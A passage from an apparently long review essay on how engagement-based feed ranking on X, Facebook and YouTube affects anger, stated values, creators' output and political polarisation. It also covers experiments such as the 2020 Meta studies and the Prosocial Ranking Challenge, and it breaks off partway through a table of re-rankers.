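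### Hostile posts and what readers wanted

Efstratiou and colleagues took their data from an audit that had examined anger more directly. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions it expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

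The design separates three explanations for anger in a ranked feed. If the anger comes from the accounts people follow, the chronological feed will contain just as much of it. If people follow calmer accounts but prefer the angriest posts from them, the ranked feed will contain more anger and people will say they want it. If the ranking promotes angry posts because people react to them, the ranked feed will contain more anger even though people do not want those posts more.

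| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
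| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

For political tweets, the results fit the third explanation. The political tweets selected by ranking were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and people wanted them less. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the ranked selection, so engagement was still some indication of what they wanted. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the ranked feed, because they assumed a platform would want people to leave in a good mood. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness.

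This is strong evidence about which tweets Twitter's ranking selected in February 2023, but weaker evidence of harm, because participants reported their feelings straight after each tweet and those feelings may not have lasted. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a team that looked only at usage would have concluded that users preferred it.

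### Feeds that clash with people's values

Epstein and colleagues asked more broadly whether the ranking promotes the values people say they hold. In September and October 2024, 715 participants rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts each participant followed, and the researchers estimated which of those values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

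The researchers compared the lists using rank correlations, which range from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated orders) to −1 (the reverse order). People's values had a correlation of 0.302 with the posts from accounts they followed, which suggests that people choose whom to follow partly by their values. The correlation with what the ranking promoted was −0.150. This is a weak tendency with many exceptions, but a system meant to learn what people like would be expected to produce a positive correlation.

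| Correlation with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values promoted by the ranking, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The second study confirmed the gap between the parties, but for Republicans the correlation became slightly positive. The ranking may therefore have worked against Democrats' values and been roughly neutral towards Republicans'.

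Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of this. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. If X gave replies a much larger weight, it would show Democrats more of the kind of posts they had argued with, leading to more arguments. In describing the study, Stanford HAI makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures do not support this for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies.

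The evidence on replies is thin. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of reactions, or about 65 if that share applies here. Epstein and colleagues took the reply weight from X's 2023 code, and X may have changed that weight by autumn 2024. They call for experiments to test their explanation.

The partisan gap may have another explanation. X's ranking promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and, to a small extent, protecting nature. A ranking that favoured conservative posts for any reason, including their higher engagement across the platform, would clash more with Democrats' values than with Republicans', even if Democrats never replied to posts.

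X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post. He confirmed that X had once favoured replies and that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger). He said that X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

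*X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) dates that change to July 2026. In the August code, the boost raises the reply weight from 5 points to 20, four times its base value. This moves friends' posts above strangers' provocative ones without lowering the strangers' scores, and it also benefits friends who pick fights. The boost could still reduce ragebait considerably, since people probably argue less angrily with friends, but Bier's tenfold figure is the company's own and nobody outside X has tested it. The study's data come from almost two years before the change.

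### Why people react to posts they don't want

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse carries a user on to the next item with probability p, and the user's reflective side still wants more with probability q. A platform can affect both probabilities only indirectly, through the kinds of posts it shows. Whether more engagement makes users better off therefore depends on the kind of post the platform adds to get it.

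The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with each wanted item worth 1.5 and the user's time worth 1 per item. One platform adds useful posts, which raise q. Another adds arguments, which raise p and slightly lower q.

| Posts the platform adds | p | q | Items per visit | Net worth of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Useful posts | 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
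| Arguments | 0.7 | 0.78 | 6.9 | −0.1 |

Visits to both platforms would grow by 15 per cent, even though one has made its users better off and the other has made visits, on balance, harmful to them. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that engagement is a reasonable guide to users' welfare for some content and a bad one for other content, and that a platform needs a little extra information, such as survey answers, to tell which kind it has.

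*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If this holds on real platforms, a company that maximises short-term engagement could lose money in the long run.

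A reply can mislead a recommender even when it isn't impulsive. Someone who corrects a false claim about vaccines may have thought carefully and may be glad to have replied, but they don't want to see ten more false claims tomorrow. The system wrongly treats the reply as a sign that they do. Making people pause before they reply would help with impulsive anger but would do nothing about this problem, which comes from giving the same weight to every kind of reply.

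### What creators learn from the ranking

The audits compare different selections from the same stock of posts, but people who post also notice what gets attention and can make more of it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on whether feeds change viewers misses this effect on what people post. That research includes Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), which found some shifts in opinion.

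Experiments can underestimate the effect of ranking, because users who are switched to a chronological feed still see posts written for an audience with ranked feeds. In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of the posts from accounts that people follow are angry before a platform introduces ranking. Creators then learn that angry posts reach more people, and the share rises to 30 per cent. The ranked feed also favours the angriest posts, so angry posts make up 40 per cent of what people see. Researchers who switch some users to a chronological feed will find 30 per cent there and 40 per cent in the ranked feed. They will report an effect of 10 percentage points, although ranking has added 20.

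Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, so earlier recommendations also influence what appears in the chronological feed.

Some evidence suggests that creators adapt to what a ranking rewards. YouTube's uploaders turned to misleading titles when the site rewarded clicks. A document that Haugen copied describes complaints from European political parties about Facebook's 2018 ranking change. A party in Poland estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80 per cent negative. This is the clearest example of creators adapting, but it is one party's estimate, and a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its own tone.

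In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether likes and reposts teach people to express outrage. They followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who got more likes and reposts than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Experiments with a simulated social network gave similar results. Ranking affects how much feedback each post gets, but the researchers did not vary the ranking.

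Judging by X's recent code, posters may have learned to seek replies. According to Mick, X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and has documented a rule that predicted replies to a labelled post don't count towards that post's place in the feed. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, but X would have little reason to write it unless such posts had become common.

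These findings do not show how large the effect is. Chandio and Nithyanand found that changes in what YouTube channels produced usually came before changes in what people watched. This is consistent with the idea that supply matters, but it does not show that the recommender caused the changes in production. Efstratiou and colleagues found that agitating accounts gained reach, so there was an incentive to agitate on Twitter in 2023, but they did not track whether other accounts copied them. To measure the whole effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for entire communities that have little contact with one another, wait for creators to adjust, and compare what they post.

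### The limits of stated values

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide. They may give survey answers that sound respectable, which is why economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements. Someone who asks for more foreign news but never opens it may be honestly describing an ideal without wanting the articles.

Feeds based on stated preferences could also become more one-sided. Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that the participant had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed contained less hostility towards the participant's own side but about as much towards the other side.

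The method may partly explain this. There were only 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The survey also asked about one tweet at a time, whereas Kim's participants thought about diversity and balance across a whole feed, which a rating of a single post can't capture. A reader might want two posts in ten to come from the other side and still answer "no" to each one.

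Epstein also worries that feeds built on values could isolate people, and called "value echo chambers" a "very scary and dark reality" when 404 Media asked about this. People already follow accounts that match their values to some extent, and sorting those accounts' posts by the same values would strengthen the match. Epstein guessed that many people also value diversity and would ask for it, but had no data on this. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds that participants ordered by their chosen values had no correlation with X's engagement ranking, so choosing one over the other would greatly change what people see.

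Milli and colleagues reduced the problem with a small change to how they ordered the many tweets that a reader had rated equally. They put tweets without hostility towards the other side first, instead of breaking ties at random. Hostile tweets became much less common, and readers did not see more from their own side than they did in the ranked or chronological feeds. The readers' ratings alone could not have produced this result, because they gave no weight to the people the hostile tweets attacked.

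## Experiments from 2023 to 2026 on whether ranking changes political attitudes

Milli and colleagues' audit recorded how people felt straight after reading tweets, but not whether months of such tweets change anyone's politics.

Longer records of what people see don't settle this either, because people partly choose their own feeds. Suppose that users whose feeds are full of partisan attacks rate the opposing party at 20 out of 100, and users with calmer feeds rate it at 35. The attacks may have lowered the ratings by 15 points, or the two groups may have differed by 15 points from the start, because people who already disliked the other party followed angrier accounts and clicked on angrier posts.

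Randomly assigning people to feeds avoids this problem, because people who dislike the other party will then be about equally common in both groups. A later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the feed.

Researchers usually report an estimate with a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, they call the result null, even though the true effect may not be zero. For example, an estimate of 0.01 standard deviations with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 rules out a large effect but not one of 0.03.

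### The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments during the 2020 American presidential election. Three of the experiments changed the feeds of consenting adults from 24 September to 23 December, and the results appeared in July 2023.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both, they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their views on issues, their feelings about the parties and their political knowledge did not change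 significantly.

In another of the experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent, according to the science news site Scimex. Participants' political attitudes did not change significantly, but they ended up knowing less about the news, evidently because reshares had been spreading a good deal of real news as well as unreliable content.

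The third experiment tested the echo chamber idea. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4 per cent of this content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 per cent from sources with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of it from like-minded sources.

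The researchers then moved all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 participants. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds almost empty.

| Share of what participants saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
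| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, which covered voting and opinions of the candidates, moved by 0.056 towards greater partisan consistency, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether the change affected particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of their 272 estimates for these groups was significant.

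The change probably removed few political posts. On a typical day, participants with the changed feed saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the others. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what a typical Facebook user saw, so perhaps three or four of the 51 removed posts were about politics. These participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they did see, which partly offset the change.

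In a blog post about the three experiments, Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about ±0.03 standard deviations. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about three quarters of a point. Cunningham complains that the papers and the public discussion mostly described the results as "no effect", without giving the size of the effects the experiments had ruled out.

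### Meta's emergency changes

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the ranking appeared to protect users against misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had altered its normal ranked feed during the experiment, making 63 temporary "break-glass" changes designed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate set of data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent from election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021.

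The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed was 24 per cent below normal on those days, it averaged about 13 per cent below normal over the whole experiment. On this rough calculation, the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one without the emergency changes, but the difference would have been about 32 per cent rather than 41 per cent.

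This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. False claims about the election were probably also more common than usual in those weeks, so the emergency changes may have had a larger effect than the 24 per cent suggests.

Few details of the changes are public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, all from a leaked memo that Jackson helped to write for the congressional inquiry into the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. One was "proportional demotion". If Facebook's software judged a post 60 per cent likely to be hate speech, Facebook cut the post's distribution by 60 per cent. Others demoted publishers with low scores for news quality and posts containing phrases associated with claims of voter fraud. Facebook had withdrawn several of the measures by early December and brought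 them back after the attack, so the ranking changed more than once during the experiment.

According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their methods and results, and said they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The original paper acknowledged that a comparison with a different ranking system might have given different results, but it did not mention the emergency changes.

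The random assignment remains valid, so the experiment still compares the two feeds people had. The dispute is about whether the ranked feed was typical of Facebook's ranking in ordinary times. If the emergency changes made it less inflammatory than usual, replacing it would have changed people's attitudes less than replacing the normal ranked feed. The other two experiments have a similar weakness, because everyone in them was using Facebook while Meta was trying to reduce inflammatory content.

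Critics also question the study's independence. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But in Tech Policy Press's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Meta had paid for the research and had not let the academics propose experiments that needed new engineering. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* adds that relying on a platform's own methods of classifying content makes findings harder to replicate.

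### Slanted suggestions on a YouTube-like site

Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) couldn't change YouTube itself, so for *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* they built a similar site and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They collected YouTube's recommendations for these videos and changed their political balance.

Participants answered questions about their views and returned a week later to watch up to five videos. They could watch or skip the first video, and they chose each later one from four suggestions. For some participants, most suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides. Everyone then answered more questions.

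The design separates the effect of the recommendations from people's existing preferences without forcing anyone to watch anything. Earlier experiments often made everyone in a group watch the same partisan video, including people who would never have chosen it.

In three experiments with 7,851 people, the slanted suggestions affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site. Their opinions on the two policies hardly changed, and the researchers found little effect on hostility between parties. The version published in 2025 added a fourth experiment, for a total of nearly 9,000 people, and the conclusion stayed the same.

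The experiment is good evidence against the idea that one evening in a filter bubble makes people noticeably more partisan. Its recommendations were more slanted than YouTube's own, so the lack of a clear effect isn't just because YouTube toned down its recommendations in 2019. But participants watched only five videos, and the researchers say that their results do not rule out effects from long exposure or on unusually susceptible people. They also acknowledge that experiments on a scale academics can afford will miss small effects.

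### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

The Meta experiments changed the order of posts or the sources they came from, which affected hostile posts only indirectly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted those posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, the final version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025.

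The researchers recruited 1,256 Americans who used X, identified as Democrats or Republicans, and had feeds in which at least 5 per cent of posts were political. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server, which returned it in a new order about three seconds later. This method let the researchers run the experiment without X's cooperation.

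A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants normally saw.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and nobody's feed changed for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. The researchers measured how warmly people felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

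| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen, compared with the control group | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while using X | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

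The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Those for the final survey come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. The evidence as a whole is stronger because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, and because the answers people gave while using X are consistent with the final survey. Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

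Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-run growth in affective polarisation in the United States. This gives a sense of scale, but the changes were measured the day after a one-week experiment, whereas the growth has lasted for decades. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people like the other party less, but not how much of that hostility is due to X's ranking. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranking that rewards engagement could therefore show people more hostility by showing them more political posts.

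### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

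Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers therefore ran two experiments at once. They switched the algorithm on for some users of the chronological feed and off for some users of the ranked feed. In each case, the control group kept the feed it already had.

| Outcome | Switched on (percentage points) | Switched off (percentage points) |
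|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off was. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. That shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with.

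If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. Instead, it rose by 0.017, and the P value that Gauthier and colleagues report implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a complete reversal. The experiment that switched the algorithm off had about three times as many people as the other, so a lack of data does not explain the difference between their results.

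Their explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. In 2023 X's ranking showed people more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. It also raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and of liberal posts by 1.0. People who had the algorithm switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that a chronological feed would show these people about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it showed the control group, or roughly 24 in every 100 instead of 15.

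Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has already chosen to follow some accounts that the algorithm introduced. Switching to a chronological feed removes posts from accounts they don't follow, but all the accounts they do follow remain. Their feed therefore changes less than it seems to, and their opinions may not change.

This explanation is plausible, but new follows probably don't account for the whole shift in opinion. Only about 4 more people in every 100 followed conservative accounts. If those people alone had produced an average shift of 0.12 standard deviations, each would have had to move by about three standard deviations, which is hardly credible. Posts that people saw in the ranked feed without following anyone new must have contributed too, unless many people who already followed conservative accounts followed more of them. People persuaded by a post may also stay persuaded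 after the posts stop.

The two groups may also have responded differently because they differed from the start. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for these differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as wanting to control what one reads. The finding about switching the algorithm on also comes from only 1,206 people, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

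### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Feelings about the parties | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| YouTube-like site | One session | Little change | Little change |
| X, hostile posts, 2024 | 7 days | Over 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | Not a main outcome |
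| X, algorithm on, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X, algorithm off, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

Short exposure can't fully explain why the changed feed on Facebook didn't affect people's feelings, because Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X changed them in seven days. Cunningham notes that people answered Meta's surveys after an average of about a month and a half of the changed feed, which is several times as long. Longer exposure might still strengthen an effect or weaken it. The six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on three platforms, is one of the few experiments long enough to look for either.

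The experiments' results probably depended more on how much they changed people's exposure to hostility than on how long they lasted. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention reduced uncivil posts by about a tenth, or 1.24 a day. Piccardi and colleagues' intervention reduced hostile posts by nine tenths, and moved a median of 22 a day down the feed. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap is large enough to explain why only Piccardi and colleagues found an effect.

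The results may conflict less than they seem to. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the rise of 2.11 degrees is about 0.08 standard deviations. The lower end of its interval is less than 0.01 standard deviations, which would also be too small for Meta's experiments to detect.

The platform matters partly because it determines how much politics people see. Nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7 per cent of what a typical Facebook user saw in 2020. X's ranking also favoured one side, so it could push opinion in a consistent direction. But the null result from switching the algorithm off also came from X, so differences between platforms cannot fully explain why the experiments' results differ.

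Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the Meta studies because the Facebook and Instagram of 2020 no longer exist. Instagram, for example, has since made its feed much more algorithmic to compete with TikTok, so a chronological feed would now remove far more of what its users see.

The results also differ partly because of which outcomes were measured. Gauthier and colleagues agree with the Meta studies on affective polarisation. They found a shift in opinions about issues and current events, which may change more easily than feelings about the parties.

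A measure of polarisation can also miss a shift in which both sides move in the same direction. Suppose the average liberal scores 30 on a scale from left to right and the average conservative 70. If both move 3 points to the right, the gap between them is still 40. Nyhan and colleagues measured whether people's positions became more consistent with their own side. A shift to the right would make conservatives more consistent and liberals less so, and the two changes could cancel out. The Meta experiments could therefore have missed a small shift of this kind, though their results show no sign of one.

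Results also depend on what the survey questions ask. In a 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for a month and reported that political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham points out that much of this came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. Answers to the two questions about feelings towards the parties did not change significantly. People who leave Facebook see less of the news it shows, so their answers to the question about news can change without their becoming less polarised.

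Participants' earlier years of using ranked feeds help to explain why switching to chronological feeds produced null results. Guess and colleagues could only remove the algorithm for people who were already used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect when they did the same on X. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had also been using ranked feeds, yet their feelings changed within a week. This is probably because the browser extension demoted hostile posts from every account, including those participants followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves those posts in place. An experiment with people opening their first account would better test the initial effects of ranking.

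Increasing exposure to partisan content may also have a larger effect than reducing it. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce it for ethical reasons and note that increasing it might have polarised people more. Piccardi and colleagues' results only slightly support this. They added far fewer hostile posts in one experiment than they removed in the other, and feelings changed by about the same amount in both.

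### Effects on whole societies

All of these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can miss how creators adapt to the ranking and any other effect that reaches everyone. Suppose ranking widens the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 6 points. One point comes from a person's own feed, and the other 5 come from everyone else's, because friends repeat what they have read and politicians and newspapers adopt the same tone. If researchers give a calmer feed to a few thousand people out of 200 million, those people lose 1 point, but the other 5 still reach both them and the control group. The researchers would correctly measure an effect of 1 point, which is a sixth of the total effect of ranking.

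Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would measure. The experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 per cent for a month and a half, did not change what their friends and family saw, and took place after Facebook had already cut back on partisan material. An individual effect of 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the experiments to detect reliably, would then correspond to a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6. For comparison, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. But the multiplier is a rough judgement, and if the individual effect is zero, multiplying it gives no estimate of effects that reach people in other ways.

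Changing the feed also does not change the platform's other recommendations. In a letter to *Science*, Messing points out that platforms suggest friends, pages and groups, and that these suggestions may polarise people's networks. If they do, participants with a new feed would still have the contacts they had made through earlier suggestions.

Changing the ranking for whole communities would capture more of these effects, but 20 regions provide far fewer independent comparisons than 20,000 people, and national politics would still affect every region. D'Ignazi and colleagues' news-ranking experiment did something similar on a small scale, but it examined only what people read.

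To study effects on a whole country, researchers therefore have to rely on historical evidence, which is less conclusive than an experiment. Cunningham thinks this evidence suggests that social media is not the main cause of polarisation in the United States. Polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media appeared. Cable television and talk radio still spread a lot of partisan content, and Cunningham guesses that social media supplies only about a quarter of the political news people see.

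Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation also grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. This is strong evidence that something else was driving it in those years, but the period ends before Twitter introduced its ranked timeline and before Facebook began favouring "meaningful social interactions". In the comparison between countries, which runs to 2020, affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others while social media spread through all of them. Ranking might still worsen polarisation in a country that is already dividing for other reasons, but it does not seem to divide every country where it is used.

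## Attempts by researchers, platforms and regulators to change the objective

Engineers can change what a recommender promotes without first determining how much polarisation it has caused. They need software that can detect the quality they want more or less of, and a way to use its output in the ranking.

### From human labels to ranking scores

Stray and colleagues found in their 2021 case studies that large companies usually change a recommender's objective by training a classifier on examples that people have labelled and using it to adjust the ranking. YouTube demoted borderline videos this way.

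Companies often tried simpler measures first. To detect clickbait, Facebook compared a post's clicks with its shares, presumably because few people share an article that has just disappointed them. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled. The classifiers worked better than measures designed by hand. Stray and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of human feedback and the more flexible models.

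Engineers can use a classifier for a quality such as clickbait at three points. They can add the quality to the goals the ranking model learns during training. They can measure it when they compare new versions of the system, and prefer the version that shows less clickbait. Or they can leave the model unchanged and move or remove individual items as it runs. Measuring the quality when comparing versions could also help with the problem Krueger and colleagues identified, that choosing versions by clicks alone favours those that happen to change their users.

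Even a fairly accurate classifier can make many mistakes when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of posts are hateful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 2 per cent of harmless posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 90 hateful ones and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the posts it demotes are harmless.

The mistakes may also affect some people more than others. Stray and colleagues cite evidence of racial and gender bias in classifiers of "toxic" comments. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which people who quoted racist abuse to object to it found that platforms treated their posts as hate speech.

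Misinformation is harder still to classify, because the text or video alone may not show whether a claim is true. Checking a video can mean finding and interviewing a witness. Facebook therefore relied on people to make the original judgement, and its classifiers mainly recognised sources with a poor record and near-copies of items that had already been debunked.

### How bridging works

Most of these classifiers identify content to show less often. Bridging-based ranking instead favours content valued by people on both sides of a divide. X uses it in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts, and Meta has used it to rank comments.

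In a simple version, the designers choose a divide, such as the one between Democrats and Republicans, and estimate how highly each side would rate each post. They then rank posts by the lower of the two ratings. The table gives invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at a Republican senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
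| Insult aimed at a Democratic senator | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Report on a veterans' bill that both parties support | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Accurate report that a Republican senator took a bribe | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |

Ranking posts by their average rating puts the insult to the Republican ahead of the report on the veterans' bill, because Democrats' high ratings of the insult offset Republicans' low ones. Ranking by the lower of the two parties' ratings puts the report first, because a post then needs good ratings from both parties to rank highly.

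A weakness of bridging is that it gives the bribery report the same score as the insult, although voters in both parties have good reason to want to know about the bribery. Bridging measures approval on both sides and does not check whether a post is true or important. A platform that used it for news would need another way to protect accurate reports that one side dislikes.

Another approach is to look for qualities in people's writing that might help them get along, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has trained classifiers to recognise these qualities. It offers these classifiers through Perspective, a service that many websites already used to detect abusive comments.

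### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested both kinds of bridging on real feeds, along with two other ideas. Three of the five ranking algorithms they tested came from a competition they ran for researchers, judged by a panel of academics. The organisers chose the other two, which used Jigsaw's classifiers and were partly funded by Jigsaw.

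| Re-ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage down |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat |
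| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 per cent of the feed |

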